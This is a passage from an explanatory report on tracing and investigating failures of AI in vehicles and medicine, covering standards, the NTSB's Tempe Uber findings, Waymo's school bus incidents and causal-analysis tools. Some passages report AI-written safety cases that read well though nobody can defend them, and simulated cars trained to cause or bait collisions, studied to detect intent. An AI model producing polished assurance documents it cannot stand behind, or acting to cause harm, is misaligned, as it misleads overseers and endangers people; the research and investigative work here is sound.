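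The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, in 2024. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which needs less international agreement than a full standard. Two earlier standards cover different sources of harm. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error, and ISO 21448 deals with systems that work as built but are not good enough for the situation. Failing to detect a pedestrian could fall under either, and ISO/PAS 8800 applies both approaches to learned components. It calls for safety requirements specific to the AI, an analysis of the datasets, and an assurance argument, which serves the same purpose as the safety case in AMLAS.

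Aviation's counterpart, ARP6983/ED-324, is still a draft. SAE and EUROCAE planned to publish it in June 2026, after a first ballot that drew about 1,800 comments, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists a target date of December 31, 2026. Documents on applying it to particular uses should follow in June 2027.

The draft treats one or more models, together with the data processing they need, as a single "machine learning constituent". Conventional tracing continues down to the edge of this constituent, and the new process applies inside it. The first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It goes no higher than level C, which excludes any system whose failure might destroy an aircraft. It also excludes human factors, although the Austin school bus incident suggests that a person's reply can matter as much as a model's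 output.

| Approach | Status | What the auditor receives |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | In use | Requirements, design, code, tests and results, linked in both directions |
| W-shaped process | Non-binding guidance | Data requirements and datasets, the training plan, test results before and after installation, and an independent review of the data |
| AMLAS | Published method, voluntary | A safety case in six parts, with data requirements, development logs and verification results |
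| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published specification | AI safety requirements, dataset analyses, test evidence and an assurance argument |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | Evidence for each objective, with more demanded where a failure would be worse |

### A missed pedestrian at dusk

In a hypothetical example, an automated car hits a woman in a dark coat as she crosses the road at 5:12 p.m. in November, before the street lights come on. The investigator has the car's log and full access to the company's files.

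According to the log entry, the detector gave the woman scores of 0.43, 0.46 and 0.44 in three successive images. The car brakes for a pedestrian only when the score reaches 0.50. The entry also contains a hash that identifies the model as version 7.3.

The release record for model version 7.3 shows that engineers had raised the threshold from 0.40 to 0.50 because passengers complained about needless braking. All three scores would have passed the old threshold. The record also lists dataset 41 as the training data.

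**The training data.** Dataset 41 has 400,000 images of pedestrians, of which 6,000, or 1.5%, come from dusk.

The data requirement was that at least 20% of the images show pedestrians after sunset. In the dataset, 24% did, but nearly all of these images came from lit streets.

In the hazard analysis, the safety team had listed "fails to detect a pedestrian in poor light" as a severe hazard. Whoever turned this into a data requirement wrote "after sunset" instead of "poor light", so the dataset could meet the requirement even if it contained hardly any images from dusk.

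In the final test, the detector missed 160 of 40,000 pedestrians, or 0.4%, within the company's limit of 0.5%. At dusk it missed 18 of 600, or 3%. The safety director saw both figures and approved the release on the grounds that only 4% of the pedestrians a car meets are out at dusk.

The investigator can check that reason. Away from dusk, the detector missed 142 of 39,400 pedestrians, or 0.36%. The share of all misses that happen at dusk is therefore

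(0.04 × 3%) / (0.04 × 3% + 0.96 × 0.36%) ≈ 26%

Dusk accounts for 4% of the pedestrians but about a quarter of the misses. The director's figure was correct, but it was a poor reason to accept the risk. A regulator can now ask why the company set no separate limit for dusk and whether anyone considered keeping the lower threshold then.

### Where the trace fails

The investigator still does not know whether the shortage of dusk images caused the low scores. The woman's coat or her position in the picture may have mattered more. The files record what went into training and what came out, but nobody can trace 6,000 images through millions of parameters to a score of 0.46. However good the records are, finding the cause takes experiments on the model.

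The link between the hazard and the data requirement is also weak, because somebody has to turn a phrase such as "poor light" into numbers, and no calculation gives the right ones. Werner and colleagues identify this translation, from assumptions about the whole system to requirements for its learned part, as the main gap in EASA's framework. Developers can at least record who chose the numbers, what alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. Without that record, the investigator would find a rule about sunset but no explanation for it.

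The trace can also stop at a model trained by another company. Many developers build on such models and may never see the data used to train them. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a scenario where a robotics company wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. The company would benefit from a safety case for the agent itself, but the developers of the most advanced models do not currently supply one. An investigator would then be able to trace a decision only to the agent's product name and version number.

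### Putting explanations into medical safety files

Medical developers face the same gap, and some researchers have tried to narrow it by explaining the model. The ventilator networks described earlier come from such work at York. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues used explanation methods to produce evidence about a model of this kind. They then placed this evidence in the argument of a safety case to show which claims it could support.

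A clinician could, for example, compare the inputs that most influenced the model with those doctors consider when making the same decision. Close agreement would support a claim that the model had learned something medically sensible, but would not show that it was accurate enough. The researchers concluded that explanations are valuable in a safety case but cannot assure safety alone. They used past hospital records, so the study does not show whether the evidence would still be valid once doctors began to act on the predictions.

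Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, proposes something similar for England's National Health Service. Two NHS standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that deploy the software, already require a hazard log and a clinical safety case. The hazard log lists what could go wrong and what controls each risk. Neither standard specifies how to document the reasoning of a learned model.

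Gigiu would add explanations to these files without creating new ones. The hazard log would include a ranking of the inputs that matter most across all patients. The risk management file would include explanations of individual predictions, and the clinical evaluation report would include evidence that clinicians can understand them. The safety case would summarise the findings and link them to its claims. After the system enters service, staff would watch for changes in the explanations, which could be an early sign that the model no longer suits its patients.

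Suppose a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, turns out to depend heavily on whether a doctor has ordered a particular blood test. It might then warn too late about the patients who need the warning most, those whom no doctor yet suspects of having sepsis. An ordinary accuracy report might not reveal this problem. Once it is found, a safety officer could record it as a hazard, ask for the model to be tested on such patients and assign someone to follow it up.

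This is still a proposal by one independent researcher, who illustrates it with a simulated sepsis system rather than a hospital trial. Gigiu overstates the contrast with ordinary software by suggesting that an AI system can produce different outputs from identical inputs. Some do, but a fixed model with no random element always returns the same output for the same input. The greater risk for the hazard log is an explanation that does not match what the model did, because staff could then spend time controlling a hazard that does not exist.

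### Does a complete file mean that anyone understands the system?

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll makes the best-known case for this record-keeping in *Outlining Traceability* (2021). Many policies require AI to be accountable without specifying what developers should do. Kroll argues that traceability makes this requirement practical. Developers must be able to show how a system worked, how they created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains its behaviour. He also compares these requirements with the available tools and finds gaps.

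The dusk example supports him. The trace lets a regulator question a named director about a particular reason for accepting a particular risk, as Bovens's definition of accountability calls for. Without it, the regulator could only ask the company why its car hit someone, and the company could reply that no detector is perfect.

People can, however, produce all the right documents without understanding the system. Britain's Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft when one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case had missed serious design flaws behind the fire, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An auditor who checked only that every hazard had an entry and a signature could have passed the safety case.

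Barrett and colleagues think this danger is growing because companies are under pressure to release AI systems quickly and increasingly use AI to write the documents. A safety case used to show that the people who wrote it understood the system, because they could hardly have written it otherwise. A language model can now produce one that reads well even if nobody at the company could defend it.

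They propose that whoever makes the decision should also sign a statement of what they do and do not understand about the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why the company is considering that decision rather than another. The decision-maker has to be able to reason about each of these, explain it, predict the effects of a change, challenge it and revise it. The decision-maker may rely on experts for some parts, but has to say which parts and why the experts deserve that trust.

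The statement lists what the decision-maker does not understand and whether the decision depends on each item. The safety director in the dusk example could admit to not knowing how the network calculates a score, because the decision rests on measured results. Not knowing why the detector missed about eight times as many people at dusk is different, because the decision depends on whether that could get worse in winter. The director would have to find out, give good grounds for relying on somebody who knows, or refuse to approve the release.

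The proposal also includes tests, such as defending the safety case without help from AI or finding the flaw in a plausible but wrong answer written by an AI. These are harder to fake than a signature, but someone independent has to run them, or a company could have an AI draft the statement of understanding too. Barrett and colleagues have not yet tried the tests on real decision-makers. They worked through the robotics scenario and an argument about the risks of superhuman AI, and report that the exercise led them to change the system and the decision as well as the paperwork. They were applying their own method, so others need to repeat the exercise.

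## Reconstructing an accident from its records

In the invented dusk crash, the investigator began with a full log and access to every file. Real investigators have to collect records from several owners and find where those records conflict. One of the best-documented examples is the first pedestrian death in a collision with a self-driving test car.

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo SUV hit her at 39 mph and killed her. Uber's self-driving unit had fitted the car with a driving system still under development, which was in control at the time. An Uber employee, the operator, sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated for 20 months and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by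 Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### The last six seconds

Uber gave investigators the driving system's data for the whole trip, video of the road and of the operator, and a record of everything on the tablet she used to communicate with the system. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber also played back the sensor data at the investigators' request, and the investigators used it to build a timeline. The lidar listed in the table is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

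| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label given to Herzberg | Predicted path | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | The system detected her for the first time |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary | It treated her as a new object with no history |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | The label changed, so she had no history again |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | The label held long enough to give her a history |
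| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and other | Switched between stationary and along the left lane | Each switch erased the history |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | The history was lost again |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | The label held |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | The system planned to steer around her to the right |
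| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | That plan no longer worked; the system held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | The system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | The operator turned the wheel, which switched the system off |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane, and treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. Whenever the label changed, it discarded the earlier positions. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily from left to right as a series of new objects, each either standing still or travelling up the next lane. Even the plan to steer right would have taken the car towards the space she was walking into.

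The car slowed by more than 4 mph before the alert for a right turn at the next junction. An investigator who had only the speeds could mistake this for a late reaction to Herzberg.

### From the software to the state

By the time the software recognised that a collision was coming, avoiding it would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber had limited deceleration to 7 m/s², about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. If an emergency required more than these limits allowed, the system began "action suppression", a one-second pause in which it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not warn the operator when the pause began. After the pause, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision altogether.

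Uber told investigators that it had added the pause because false alarms might make the car brake or swerve violently. Removing the pause alone would have achieved little here, because braking that increases at 5 m/s³ takes 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum of 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained.

Better prediction would have given the car more time, but the designers had left crossing outside a crosswalk off the list of goals the software could assign to a pedestrian. Others at Uber knew that people jaywalked. The company trained its operators with motorised dummies that simulated jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered real ones.

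The Volvo also had emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but it was off whenever Uber's system was on. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results may be optimistic, since Volvo assumed perfect sensors and the car was travelling near the pedestrian function's 43 mph limit. But Uber later moved its own radars to another frequency and kept Volvo's braking on, so engineers could have solved at least the radar problem before the crash.

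With both braking systems held back, stopping the car depended on the operator. Video shows that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds, looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time to prevent the crash. It attributed her distraction to automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB's explanation is plausible, based on research into other operators, but her own records show only where she looked.

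Uber could have noticed the problem, because a camera faced the operator. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked hers before the crash. Managers who checked recordings found 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year. About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in each car, which let it test more cars. The company had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager without experience in safety management.

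Neither Arizona nor NHTSA required anything better from the company. Arizona did not ask developers for a safety plan if a person was in the car. NHTSA invited developers to submit safety assessments but did not require or evaluate the assessments. Only 16 companies had submitted one by the time of the NTSB's report, although 62 held permits to test in California.

### The probable cause and what followed

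The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to address their complacency as contributing causes, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight as contributing factors.

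The probable cause does not explain why the car failed to brake. The recommendations reflect the rest of the report better, since all six are addressed to organisations: two to NHTSA, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle authorities, and one to Uber.

Uber suspended the operator, then laid her off when it closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. In 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Prosecutors had announced in 2019 that they saw no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020, Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora.

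Before the sale, Uber had resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It put two employees in each car again and set up a safety department. The new software kept an object's history when its label changed, allowed for jaywalkers and no longer paused before emergency braking. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but tests at 25 mph cannot show that this would hold at 45 mph.

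Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through the new software. According to the company, the software labelled Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have braked in time. Because the new version differed in many ways, this result supports the changes as a whole but not any particular one.

### What a passenger display could have said

Uber had stopped carrying passengers four months before the crash, and the operator's tablet showed only the route and the car's movement. But a passenger watching a screen that described what the software was doing might have seen an unknown object reported outside the car's path, then a vehicle in the next lane, then a bicycle in the next lane, and then a manoeuvre around a stationary object. Every message would have matched the software's calculations, yet until the last second or so they would all have suggested that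 the situation was under control.

The investigators' best clue was that the system kept changing its label for the object it had detected. A designer would probably have hidden this from passengers, since a screen that flickers between "vehicle" and "unknown" is distracting and alarming. Passengers also couldn't have learned from messages about the car's surroundings that Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking or that nobody was checking the videos of the operator.

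### What the investigators did not need

The NTSB report doesn't explain how the software arrived at the labels "vehicle", "other" or "bicycle". It attributes the failure to classify Herzberg as a pedestrian to the missing crosswalk in one passage and to the general difficulty of identifying objects in another. The first explanation fits poorly with the report's description of the software, in which being away from a crosswalk affected the goal assigned to a pedestrian, not the label.

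The NTSB's conclusions do not depend on settling this. The investigators could explain the missing response without looking inside a neural network, using the rules that people had written around the labels, such as those for discarding an object's history and for holding back the brakes. Engineers could correct these rules even if the labels remained unreliable. The NTSB argued that a developer should expect labeling mistakes and add other layers of protection.

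Without an explanation of how the model worked, however, investigators could not say whether the software would be as unreliable with other people pushing bicycles. The approach also relies on the system having separate parts, because a single network might have produced no labels or predicted paths to record.

### Four steps of a reconstruction

Other investigators can follow the same method by aligning the clocks, establishing what happened, finding the first departure from intended behaviour, and tracing the choice behind it.

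**Aligning the clocks.** In Tempe, the investigators measured time backwards from the impact. The precision needed depends on the question. Streaming records accurate to the minute were enough to show that the television show was playing from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., but establishing the order of the labels required times accurate to a tenth of a second.

To establish what happened, investigators can best check a record against another one with a different owner. Volvo's modules had stored between 8 and 15 seconds of data, which matched Uber's data on how the car moved. The NTSB could not use Volvo's data to confirm the labels and had only Uber's data for those. Uber's cooperation therefore mattered a great deal, as the missing Tesla snapshot and Cruise's incomplete report show.

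The operator said that she had been using the tablet just before the crash and that her own phone was in her purse, but the tablet's data showed that she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes. The video was misleading too, because it made the road look darker than it was. Four nights after the crash, police drove the same car towards an officer in dark clothes who was holding a bicycle, and the driver could see the officer from 637 feet away.

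Early findings may change as the reconstruction continues. Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010* put the first detection at about 6 seconds before impact and the decision that emergency braking was needed at 1.3 seconds. KQED reported from the same document that the system was not designed to alert the driver. The final timeline includes an alert, but it came far too late to help.

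Investigators should look for the first departure from intended behaviour by each person and component. The software's first departure was the wrong label at 5.6 seconds. The operator's came much earlier, when she let the show play while she was at the wheel, despite a ban on phone use. If investigators had looked only for the earliest departure overall, they would have found only the phone. Discarding the history and pausing the brakes were not departures, because the designers intended the software to do both. In such cases, the investigator has to question what the designers intended.

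The NTSB established why Uber paused the brakes and switched off Volvo's system, but it attributed these decisions to the company without naming who made or approved them. That is enough for a safety investigation, but a body that wants to question the person responsible would also need approval records like those in the dusk example.

### Waymo and the school buses

The investigation into how Waymo's cars behave around school buses began with evidence from outside the company and has not yet completed these steps. NHTSA opened an evaluation in October 2025 because of a media report about a car in Atlanta. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, lists no reports from the manufacturer. By January 2026, the school district in Austin had counted about two dozen cases, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*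 (2026), and the NTSB had begun its own investigation. None of the cases involved a collision, but cameras on Austin's buses film passing vehicles, which gave investigators a record that Waymo did not control.

The NTSB has published the order of events in the January 12 incident, in which the remote agent wrongly answered "No", but not the exact times. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it, and another passed from the Waymo car's direction before the agent replied. The Waymo car drove on, and the car behind it followed. It is not known whether the passing traffic influenced the agent.

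The car had stopped as the law requires, so the agent's answer is the first point in the published account where something clearly went wrong. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) treated that answer as the cause in its headline, although the NTSB had not determined one. An equally hasty account of the Tempe crash would have named the operator's phone use as the cause. In Austin, investigators still have to establish whether Waymo intended its software to recognise the bus's signals without help, and whether the software could overrule a person when the stop arms were in view.

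Waymo changed its software before anyone had answered these questions. It issued a recall in December 2025, after Texas officials had reported at least 19 illegal passes of stopped school buses, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). More followed in January, and the NTSB later added one from March 25 to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

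The repeated incidents do give investigators a set of similar cases to compare, which they lacked in Tempe. They could separate the cases in which a car stopped and sent a request for help from those in which it drove past without sending one. Frequent wrong answers from the agents would suggest a problem with their training, their screens or the wording of the prompt. If most of the cars sent no request, investigators would need to look first at how the software recognises a stopped bus.

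## Testing what would have changed the decision

Investigators can compare Waymo's school bus incidents with one another to see what made a difference. After a single crash they have no such comparison, so they need a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if some fact had been different. A timeline is not enough, because it shows the order of events but not which of them mattered. In Tempe, the one-second pause in braking came just before the impact, but removing the pause alone would have achieved little.

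The simplest counterfactual test is the but-for test, which courts often use. Under this test, A is a cause of B if B would not have happened without A. Applying it requires knowledge that the log does not contain. In Kacianka and colleagues' example of the cleaning robot and the broken vase, the robot's bumper registers a contact 15 seconds after the previous one. This means little until we know that the robot takes about 30 seconds to cross the room and about 5 seconds between contacts when it turns. It then seems likely that the robot hit something other than a wall.

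One proposal is to draw a diagram of the logged events with two types of arrow. Solid arrows mark causal links that appear in the log, and dashed arrows mark links that should exist according to the robot's design and the laws of physics. A judge can then see which parts of the explanation rest on observation and which on assumption.

### When two failures are each enough

The but-for test does not work when either of two failures alone would have caused the harm. *Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2021) gives the example of two drivers who collide at a junction. Alice was texting and Bob ran a red light. If Alice had not been texting, Bob would still have caused the crash, so by this test her texting was not a cause. The same reasoning applies to Bob's running the light, so the crash has no cause under this test.

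The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition that deals with such cases. It uses a structural causal model, which consists of three parts:

M = (U, V, F)

U contains the background variables, which the model takes as given. V contains the variables it sets out to explain, and F contains an equation for each variable in V. Once an investigator has filled in the background from the records, the equations determine everything else. For the junction, the equation is

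crash = Alice texts or Bob runs the light

Under the version of the definition that Kacianka uses, something is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions. First, both the cause and the outcome must have happened. Second, changing the cause must prevent the outcome, though the investigator may hold some other variables at their actual values. Third, no part of the cause can pass this second test by itself.

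Changing only Alice's behaviour, or only Bob's, would not prevent the crash, but changing both would. The actual cause is therefore both failures together, and each driver's conduct is part of that cause.

Holding other variables fixed matters most in systems with backups. Suppose a ventilator's main controller sends a harmful command, and its backup would have sent the same command if the main controller had not. The main controller's command is not a cause under the but-for test, because the harm would have happened anyway. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, an investigator can hold the backup to what it actually did, which was send nothing. Removing the main controller's command then prevents the harm, so the command counts as a cause.

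There are competing definitions of an actual cause. Kacianka quotes Halpern as admitting that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any of them is right, only that a definition is useful.

### A causal model of the Tempe crash

Kacianka applies this method to the Tempe crash using seven true-or-false variables. The table shows the version in which the operator can take over at any time.

| Variable | True if | Equation |
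|---|---|---|
| U | Uber acts on its own software or on Volvo's emergency braking | Taken from the background |
| V | Volvo's emergency braking is enabled | Taken from the background |
| D | The operator tries to change the car's path | Taken from the background |
| S | Uber's software tries to change the path | S = U |
| E | Volvo's emergency braking tries to change the path | E = V and not U |
| T | The car takes evasive action | T = S or E or D |
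| P | The car hits the pedestrian | P = not T |

The three background values allow eight combinations, and a collision occurs only when U, V and D are all false. Setting U to true makes S true, so the car takes evasive action and misses the pedestrian. Uber is therefore a cause. Setting D to true also prevents the collision, so the operator is a cause too.

The model also covers two other designs. In one, the operator's input goes through Uber's software, so S = U or D, and the operator remains a cause. In the other, nobody inside can influence the car, so the equations no longer include D and the operator cannot be a cause of the crash.

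Volvo's position is less clear. Kacianka rules the company out because Uber always disabled Volvo's braking system. But in the equations, that system is disabled only when U is true, and then Uber's software also takes evasive action and nobody is hit. In the one combination that produces the crash, setting V to true prevents it, so Volvo passes the same test as Uber.

The trouble is that U stands for two separate decisions. An investigator could replace it with B, which is true if Uber's software takes evasive action, and K, which is true if Uber leaves Volvo's braking on. The equation for the car's response becomes

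T = B or (V and K) or D

In the real crash, V was true because Volvo had supplied a working system, while B, K and D were false.

| What changes | Does the car hit the pedestrian? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes |
| Uber's software takes evasive action (B true) | No |
| Uber leaves Volvo's braking on (K true) | No |
| The operator takes evasive action (D true) | No |
| Volvo supplies no emergency braking (V false) | Yes |

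Uber is now a cause through two of its decisions, and the operator is also a cause, but Volvo no longer is. The facts of the crash are the same in both models, so Volvo's status changed only because the modeller described Uber's role differently.

Both versions also assume that any attempt to avoid the pedestrian succeeds. Volvo's simulations suggest that its braking system would almost always have prevented the collision, although in a few of them the car still hit her at low speed. In those cases, leaving the system on might still have saved her life. A model that includes only whether the car hits her cannot show that difference.

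Kacianka considers only people and organisations when deciding who could be accountable, although the software and the brakes are also part of the causal chain. Removing the operator's influence would make it easier to say who should answer for a crash. Kacianka observes, however, that companies may prefer to keep a person in the loop because it makes the manufacturer's accountability for the machine's wrong decisions less clear.

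Designers can also use such a model to decide what to log. If a variable has no effect on the outcome, they can justify not recording it, which saves storage and protects privacy. Leaving a variable out of the log is safe only if the model is complete. A designer who left remote agents out of a model of Waymo's cars would see no reason to log the agents' replies.

### Putting questions to the program

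*'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) presents soid, a tool that lets an investigator with access to the software query a decision program without writing the equations by hand. The investigator can ask what the program did (a factual question), whether it could have acted differently under some set of altered facts (a "might" question), and whether it would have acted the same way under all of them (a "would" question).

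In an invented example, an automated car at a junction goes if the other car is signalling a right turn or is more than 30 metres away, and otherwise waits. According to the log, the other car was 12 metres away and signalling right, and the automated car went.

The tool begins by running the program with symbols in place of some of the logged numbers, a technique called symbolic execution. Wherever the program could branch, the tool checks which branches are possible and follows each of them. This rule has three paths:

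- The signal is right, so the car goes.
- The signal is not right and the distance is more than 30 metres, so the car goes.
- The signal is not right and the distance is 30 metres or less, so the car waits.

The investigator then asks whether the car would still have gone if the signal had been different and the distance the same. The tool passes the paths, the altered facts and the question to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical constraints. The solver returns a concrete scenario in which the car waits, such as a left signal at 12 metres.

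The investigator then asks a narrower question, restoring the right turn signal and letting the distance vary from 0 to 30 metres. The solver finds no exception this time, which proves that the car would have gone at any of those distances. The turn signal alone was enough to send the car into the junction, and the investigator can now ask who chose that rule.

In symbols, let φ be the altered facts, F the actual facts, Π the program's possible paths and β the behaviour in question. The answer to a "would" question is yes if

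(φ and not F and Π) implies β

for every possible set of values. The answer to a "might" question is yes if φ, not F, Π and β are all true together for at least one set. Including "not F" excludes the actual event, so that the answer depends only on the alternatives.

The investigator repeats these steps, adding each proven answer to a list of facts about the program, until they decide there is enough evidence. Ordinary testing can't give the same assurance, because testing a thousand distances could still miss the one at which the car behaves differently.

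But the tool establishes only what the program would have decided. Judson and colleagues treat the surroundings as fixed while the program decides, so they don't have to model other drivers. An investigator needs other evidence to learn whether a different decision would have prevented the crash.

### Three cars that made the same decision

Judson and colleagues tested soid on a simulated crash. A car without the right of way entered an intersection because another car was signalling a right turn. The other car went straight on, and they collided.

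The researchers trained three versions of the decision model for use in the same general program. They rewarded the "standard" car for speed but penalised it heavily for crashing, rewarded the "impatient" car only for speed, and rewarded the "pathological" car mainly for causing crashes. All three made the same move in the logged crash, so no one could tell them apart using the log alone. The table gives the answers and the average times to compute them on a workstation. The times also cover the reverse form of each "would" question, which asks whether the car might ever have stayed still.

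| Question | Standard | Impatient | Pathological | Program paths | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the car move? | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 4.2 seconds |
| Would it always have moved, whatever the other car's signal? | No | Yes | Yes | 3 | 7.7 to 7.8 seconds |
| The same, with a third car waiting outside the intersection? | No | Yes | Yes | 3 | 16.3 to 16.7 seconds |
| Would it always have moved, whatever the signal and across a range of positions for the other car? | No | Yes | No | 19 | 139 to 280 seconds |

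The question about the signal separates the standard car from the other two, since only the standard car took the signal into account. The question about position then separates the impatient car, which always moved, from the pathological one, which sometimes waited. Judson and colleagues had reasoned that a pathological car might wait to bait the other driver into passing in front of it, and the answer is consistent with that. But the standard car sometimes waited too, so waiting is suspicious only if the car also ignored the signal.

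Analysis time rises quickly with complexity. Letting one position vary over a continuous range increased the number of paths from 3 to 19 and the time from under 8 seconds to several minutes. Adding a car that made no difference to the decision still doubled the time. A real driving system tracks dozens of objects, each with its own position and speed, so an investigator would have to choose a few quantities to vary and keep the rest fixed.

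### A fault outside the model

Another test shows why it helps to query the whole program, not only the model. Judson and colleagues trained a decision tree, a model that uses a series of yes-or-no questions, to classify patients' health risk. Its inputs included body mass index (BMI), weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. The surrounding program expected metric units but received pounds and inches, so it calculated a BMI that was far too low and classified a patient as low risk.

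They asked whether any weight would have led the program to classify the patient as high risk. The tool took about four seconds to find that such a weight exists. The size of such a weight could reveal the fault. For a patient who is 70 inches tall and weighs 250 pounds, the true BMI is about 36, but the faulty program calculates 0.05. The calculated BMI would not reach 30 until the patient weighed 147,000 pounds.

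An analyst who examined only the decision tree would find nothing wrong, because the tree responds correctly to the number it receives. In a hospital, new scales or a changed form could cause the same kind of error, and a full trace of the model's training data would not reveal it.

Neither test involved a deep neural network, the type of model that most modern systems use to recognise objects. Judson and colleagues leave this to future work and suggest using existing solvers designed for neural networks. Until then, the method is better suited to the rules around a network than to the network itself. In Tempe, an investigator could have taken the changing labels as given and asked whether the car would have braked if the software had kept Herzberg's history. The method can examine the kind of rules that discarded the history and paused the brakes, although Uber's program was much larger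 than the programs in these experiments.

### Measuring whether an agent was aiming at the harm

The pathological car raises the question of whether a harmful act had a purpose, which matters in many accountability processes. Judson and colleagues recall the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's remark that even a dog knows the difference between being stumbled over and being kicked. They sort cars into types according to their answers. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis based partly on work with several of the same researchers, instead measures how closely an agent behaves like one trying to bring about a particular outcome.

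The method needs a model of the surroundings called a Markov decision process. This lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. From any state s, an analyst can calculate three probabilities of eventually reaching the harmful outcome:

- P_max, for an agent that does everything possible to reach it
- P_min, for an agent that does everything possible to avoid it
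- P_agent, for the agent under investigation

The difference between the two extremes shows how much the agent's choices could matter. Cano Córdoba calls it agency:

σ(s) = P_max − P_min

The intention quotient places the agent on a scale between those extremes, where 0 matches the agent trying hardest to avoid the harm and 1 matches the agent trying hardest to cause it:

ρ(s) = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

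Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian, and the probability of hitting her is 10% at best and 60% at worst. The car's agency is the difference, 0.5. If its actual software gives a probability of 50%, which is 0.4 above the minimum, its intention quotient is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. On ice, the range might be only 48% to 52%. The same 50% would then give a quotient of 0.5, but that would mean very little because the car could hardly affect the outcome.

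For a sequence of events, Cano Córdoba averages the agency over all the states and gives more weight to the quotient in states where agency is high. An agent that drives straight at someone while it could still stop therefore scores higher than one that does so only after losing control. If the average agency is too low or the quotient falls in the middle of the scale, the analyst generates similar sequences with some circumstances changed and measures those too.

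The thesis demonstrates this with a simulated car that hits a pedestrian at a crosswalk. A parked truck blocked the car's view, and a puddle made the road slippery. The car's quotient was 0.73, but its agency was only 0.18, below the 0.5 Cano Córdoba required to draw a conclusion. The analysis then varied the puddle, the truck and the pedestrian's caution. With 21 sequences in total, the quotient rose to 0.84 and the agency to 0.50, enough to conclude that the car behaved as if it intended the collision. This took a little over five minutes.

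The table compares that car with two others in the same scene.

| How the car was designed | Sequences analysed | Intention quotient | Agency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To hit the pedestrian if an opportunity arose | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| To ignore the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | No conclusion |
| To drive cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

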